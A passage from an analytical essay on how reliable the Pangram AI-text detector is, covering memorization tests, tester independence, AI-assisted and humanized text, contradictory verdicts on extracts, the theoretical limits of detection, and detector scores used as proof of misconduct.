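Old test texts were almost certainly written by humans, but Pangram's training data may include the public ones, and the classifier could then label them correctly because it had memorized them.

The Chicago audit may have tested Pangram on text from its own training data. Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, are among the company's 2024 training sources, and they make up 1,300 of the audit's 1,992 test passages. Hard-negative mining makes this overlap a bigger problem, because the passages most likely to cause a false positive are the ones the model is most likely to have seen with the correct label. Pangram made no errors on the 692 passages from other sources, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1 in 230.

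A commenter had suggested that Pangram passes older prize-winning stories only because it trained on them. In July 2026, shortly before Pangram 4 came out, VeryFinePrint, a blogger who runs a community for readers of romance novels, tested this idea. VeryFinePrint bought 45 old books after finding no e-book or online scan of them, cut off the spines, scanned the pages and converted the images to text. If Pangram passes old writing only because it trained on it, it should have flagged many of these books.

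Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four, three as AI-assisted and one as AI. In all four, the conversion software, itself an AI model, had invented tables on blank pages, including one in Chinese in a novel called *Double Duty Nurse*. Pangram therefore had no false positives on the books themselves.

If the 8,029 segments were independent documents, zero errors would put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at about 1 in 2,700. The real bound is looser because the segments come from only 45 books. The test also can't distinguish memorization of these books from familiarity with similar novels, many of which Pangram may have trained on. But it does rule out the crude version of the theory, that Pangram recognizes old books and flags everything else.

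Private writing is an even better test of whether Pangram relies on memory of text it has seen. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) ran 80,000 words of his own writing through Pangram, most of them from two novels he wrote years before ChatGPT and never released. Pangram flagged none of it. The admissions essays were presumably never public either, and their error rate was about the same as the rate implied for public web pages. If Pangram relied mostly on memory, it should have done much worse on the essays.

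The company has denied the memorization charge in at least one case. Whitcomb describes a test by the blogger Cremieux, who ran 150 *Pan African Review* articles published before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none of them. Cremieux asked Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, whether the detector had trained on that publication, and Spero said it had not. Outsiders can't check this because the company doesn't publish its training data.

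### How independent are the testers?

Pangram (2025) cites the Chicago audit and the study by Russell and colleagues as evidence that its "internal testing holds up to scrutiny." The Chicago audit reasonably supports that claim, subject to the limits on sample size and overlap. The Russell study supports it for Pangram's detection of AI text, but the false-positive rate in that study was 2%, 100 times the 0.02% that the company had published six months earlier.

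Russell and colleagues received free credits from both Pangram and GPTZero. All three researchers later wrote a paper with Pangram's founders on AI use in American newspapers, so the group's later work is not independent evidence about Pangram. That collaboration seems a weak reason to doubt their January 2025 study, which came first and reported more false positives for Pangram than for its main competitor. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. Isley and colleagues had free access to GPTZero, but any resulting bias would not favor Pangram.

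The larger tests all used versions older than Pangram 4. Kharisma wrote within a week of its launch that no third party had tested it. The study of AI-generated web content has since provided one outside figure, but it is based on only two errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 83,000. Both the company's figure of 1 in 24,000 and the older claim of 1 in 10,000 fall within that range.

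## When do the low error rates stop applying?

Most of the error rates so far were measured on texts that a person wrote alone or that a language model wrote alone in its usual style. Many of the texts that teachers and editors check probably fit neither description.

### When a person and a model both wrote the text

AI-assisted text is text that a person drafted and a language model then edited or partly wrote. Suppose a student writes an essay, asks a chatbot to improve the English, and hands in a version that a detector flags. The flag is correct if it means that the wording came from a model, but it is a false positive if it means that the student didn't do the work.

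Researchers haven't settled on a definition either. The benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text* count a human text as AI prose once a language model has edited it, however lightly. In one benchmark, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Because the definitions differ, the paper gives no score for Pangram 4.1 on edited human text.

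At the University of Notre Dame, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how often Pangram 3.2 flags such text. They collected 642 abstracts of English-language papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then refined each abstract, with and without the full paper to draw on, and also wrote a new abstract from the paper. These are the shares that scored at least 0.5:

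| Text | 2013–15 (306 papers) | 2023–25 (336 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Refined with the full paper | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| Newly written from the paper | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The flags on recent originals range from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. They are not proven errors, because any of these authors could have used a chatbot and nobody knows which ones did. The older abstracts suggest that many of the flags are correct. Pangram flagged none of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15, but 40 of the 158 from 2023–25. If it mistook the normal style of those fields for AI writing, it should have flagged some of the older ones too. (It may have trained on some of them, since scientific papers are among its training sources.)

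Karr and colleagues suspect that style plays a part, because scores rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. But they calculated this correlation on originals and Gemini's rewrites together, so it may only show that Gemini uses more of these words. Missed AI text could also explain a little of the difference between fields, though far from all of the nearly 13-fold gap. Pangram flagged 92.4% of the refined theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 73.7% of the chemistry ones, so it may miss more AI use in chemistry.

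The refined abstracts from 2013–15 are the best evidence on AI assistance, since people certainly wrote the originals. Karr and colleagues present this refinement as a stand-in for help that academic guidelines allow, but their prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it would sound better, and to make at least some changes. They concede in an appendix that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar. The 64% to 80% range therefore shouldn't be applied to a student who only ran a spelling or grammar checker. Ronacher, who uses language models to fix typos, finds that this doesn't set off a detector, and the company's own tests of grammar tools are consistent with this.

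A flag is also poor evidence of how much a model contributed to a text. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the older papers and 64.4% of those it refined when given only the existing abstract. If both kinds were equally common, about 40% of the flagged abstracts would be refined ones.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict limit on false positives, partly so that light help from tools like Grammarly isn't flagged. A stricter threshold would have made little difference in Karr and colleagues' study. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the share of refined recent abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85.1% to 79.8%, and at least a quarter of the refined older abstracts scored 1.000. Pangram's "AI-assisted" labels might have done better, but the study used only the score.

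### AI text that Pangram misses

Epoch AI's June 2026 test of Pangram 3.3.2 used 495 human passages and 594 AI passages of about 500 words. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 AI passages written from a plain prompt. It missed 30 (10%) of the other 297, in which models imitated a particular author. Scientific writing accounted for 25 of those misses, a quarter of the scientific imitations, while blogging accounted for four and fiction for one.

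Epoch AI counted a "mixed" label as a miss. Of the 30 passages Pangram missed, it labeled 12 mixed and 18 human. GPTZero missed 32 of the same 297 passages, and 24 of its misses were also in scientific writing, so the weakness isn't unique to Pangram. Perhaps scientific prose leaves less room for the habits that make AI text recognizable.

Further training on one author's books had a much larger effect. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that Pangram flagged 3% of texts from models trained this way, compared with 97% of texts from prompted models. Pangram 3.2 also missed more than 96% of Karr and colleagues' AI-written and AI-refined abstracts after they ran them through one commercial humanizer, although an earlier version had caught nearly all humanized text in the 2025 Chicago audit.

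These tests differ in several ways. Epoch AI changed only the instructions to general-purpose models, while Chakrabarty and colleagues changed the model itself, so it may no longer write like the models Pangram was trained on. The two humanizer tests used different products and different kinds of text. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been useless as abstracts. Pangram has also changed since then. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that version 3.3, released in May, was better at catching humanized text. The company's high detection rate across 13 humanizers is for Pangram 4, which Karr and colleagues didn't test.

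Flags also become less reliable when the detector misses more AI text. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, 10% of them AI-written, the detector with an FPR of 0.02% made 950 correct flags and about two false ones. If everyone who used AI also used a humanizer that cut the catch rate from 95% to 4%, the detector would make only 40 correct flags and still about two false ones. The share of wrong flags would rise from 0.2% to about 4%, even though the false-positive rate would stay the same.

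### One essay, three verdicts

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes testing a year-old post after a reader accused him of using AI in it. Pangram labeled a section of about 300 words 100% AI-written, with high confidence. When he pasted in the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram labeled it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he broke the flagged section into smaller pieces, he could get those labeled human too.

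DeBoer says that no language model wrote or edited any of the essay. If so, a test of whole essays would record a correct result, but a test of 300-word extracts would record a false positive. An error rate should therefore be reported with the unit of text tested, because a rate for whole documents doesn't carry over to extracts.

The contradiction probably comes from the way Pangram processes text. Version 3.3 divided a document into windows and labeled each one, so an extract pasted in alone might be divided differently than it was within the essay. The surrounding text can also affect the label. deBoer reports that he could get human writing labeled AI by embedding it in AI text. He also points out that "100% AI" is Pangram's estimate of how much of the text is AI-written, though many people take it to mean 100% confidence.

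Checking extracts also multiplies the chances of error. An essay of 5,000 words contains 16 separate extracts of 300 words, and a columnist with 500 such essays has published 8,000 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per extract, there is a 55% chance that at least one gets a false flag, assuming independent errors. At 1 in 1,600, roughly the rate for the admissions essays of 250 to 500 words, one would expect five. A critic who tries many extracts and posts the one that came back red has shown very little, and readers of the screenshot can't tell how many others the critic tried. (DeBoer doesn't say whether his accuser did this.)

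The same problem can affect research on long texts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* classifies a book as containing "light AI text" if Pangram flags at least one of its windows but no more than a quarter of them. The old novels that VeryFinePrint scanned had about 180 segments each. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of error per segment, almost 2% of human-written novels of that length would count as containing AI text.

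Results can also change when someone repeats a scan. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) recounts how James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* rescanned three of the newspaper's op-eds that University of Maryland researchers had scanned with Pangram. All three labels changed, one from mixed to human, one from AI to mixed and one from mixed to AI. An update to Pangram or small differences in the copied text could explain this. Either way, a result is hard to check without knowing the Pangram version and the exact text scanned.

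### The theoretical limit

Some critics argue that detection must eventually fail because language models are learning to write like people. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this argument using the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

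The texts that score above a detector's threshold form one such set. The share of AI texts that the detector catches can therefore exceed its FPR by at most TV. On a graph of the share caught against the FPR, the curve can't rise above the line FPR + TV. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve, so

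AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

The same bound also gives a minimum TV for a measured AUROC. Jabarian and Imas measured an AUROC of 0.9998 for Pangram on blog posts by people and by GPT-4.1. An AUROC that high requires (1 − TV)² to be at most 0.0004, so TV must be at least 0.98. Apart from sampling error (there were 200 posts of each kind), the human and AI writing in that test barely overlapped. The result applies only to those blog posts and that model with that prompt, and TV may be much smaller when a model imitates a particular author.

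A smaller TV doesn't necessarily cause more false accusations. The same reasoning gives FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − TV, which limits only the sum of the two errors. With TV at 0.5, a detector could keep its FPR at 0.01% only by missing at least 49.99% of the AI text. If a company prioritizes a low FPR, convergence would therefore mainly cause its detector to miss more AI text. Epoch AI's imitation test fits this pattern, with no false positives and 10% of the AI text missed.

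Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will write more like humans, which they say is hard to verify. Their evidence comes from artificial data and from GPT-2, whose larger versions were closer to human text on a very coarse measure. The models in Epoch AI's test are far more advanced than GPT-2, yet Pangram caught every passage they wrote from a plain prompt. Models can apparently become much more capable without writing like humans by default. Human and AI text might also become more alike because people pick up chatbots' habits, as Requarth suggests. That would be worse for honest writers, because it could raise the false-positive rate at a given threshold.

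The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram reliably recognized the human texts in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization. The result gives little support to the Guild's argument that skilled human prose already overlaps with what models produce and that detectors can't tell the two apart.

The main reply to the bound is that TV depends on how much text the detector is given. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. With a TV of 0.1 for one sample, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, but enough samples from the same source bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so if the TV for one sample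 is halved, the detector needs about four times as much text. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

The reply is sound, but it helps least in the cases where people most want an answer, such as when a teacher has one short essay and can't collect more samples of it. Chakraborty and colleagues find that detection takes more text when the samples aren't independent, and sentences in the same essay aren't. Their proof also assumes that all the samples come from the same kind of author, which isn't true of an essay that a student and a model wrote together. When more text is available, their argument is a reason to use all of it. Other things being equal, Pangram's result for deBoer's whole essay should count for more than its result for 300 words.

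### A score as proof of misconduct

In October 2026, Pangram flagged almost all of a short story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The winner says the story is entirely his own work, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), which also cites the company's claim of one error in 24,000 cases. The probability that he is telling the truth depends on the base rate of AI-written stories as well as on that figure. The figure is also of little use for judging a story that a person wrote and a model then polished.

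Some writers now run their own drafts through Pangram before publication. The Week quotes one of them, Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, who has rewritten his own sentences so that the classifier wouldn't flag them.

Karr and colleagues argue that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. They want schools to look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. Some universities go further. According to Requarth, the University of Texas at Austin forbids using third-party AI detectors to evaluate student work.

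Requarth, who teaches at New York University, originally argued that Pangram was suitable only for studying trends across many texts. In April 2026, after consulting independent computer scientists, he withdrew that claim and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even in short passages. He still thinks the company plays down failures in real use, where its published error rates deserve skepticism.

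Spero mostly defends the tool's accuracy. In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), he says that people distrust Pangram because a dozen earlier detectors were bad. He has also argued that it detects signals much deeper than surface style. This is a fair answer to people who judge Pangram by the detectors of 2023, but even accurate detection of AI wording doesn't show whether a student broke a school's rules.

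In their 2024 report, Emi and Spero warn against using the classifier alone to decide whether someone cheated or plagiarized, and call for other evidence as well. The company's written advice is thus close to its critics' position. Requarth contrasts it with Spero's later posts on X, which named individual journalists and presented Pangram's results as "receipts."
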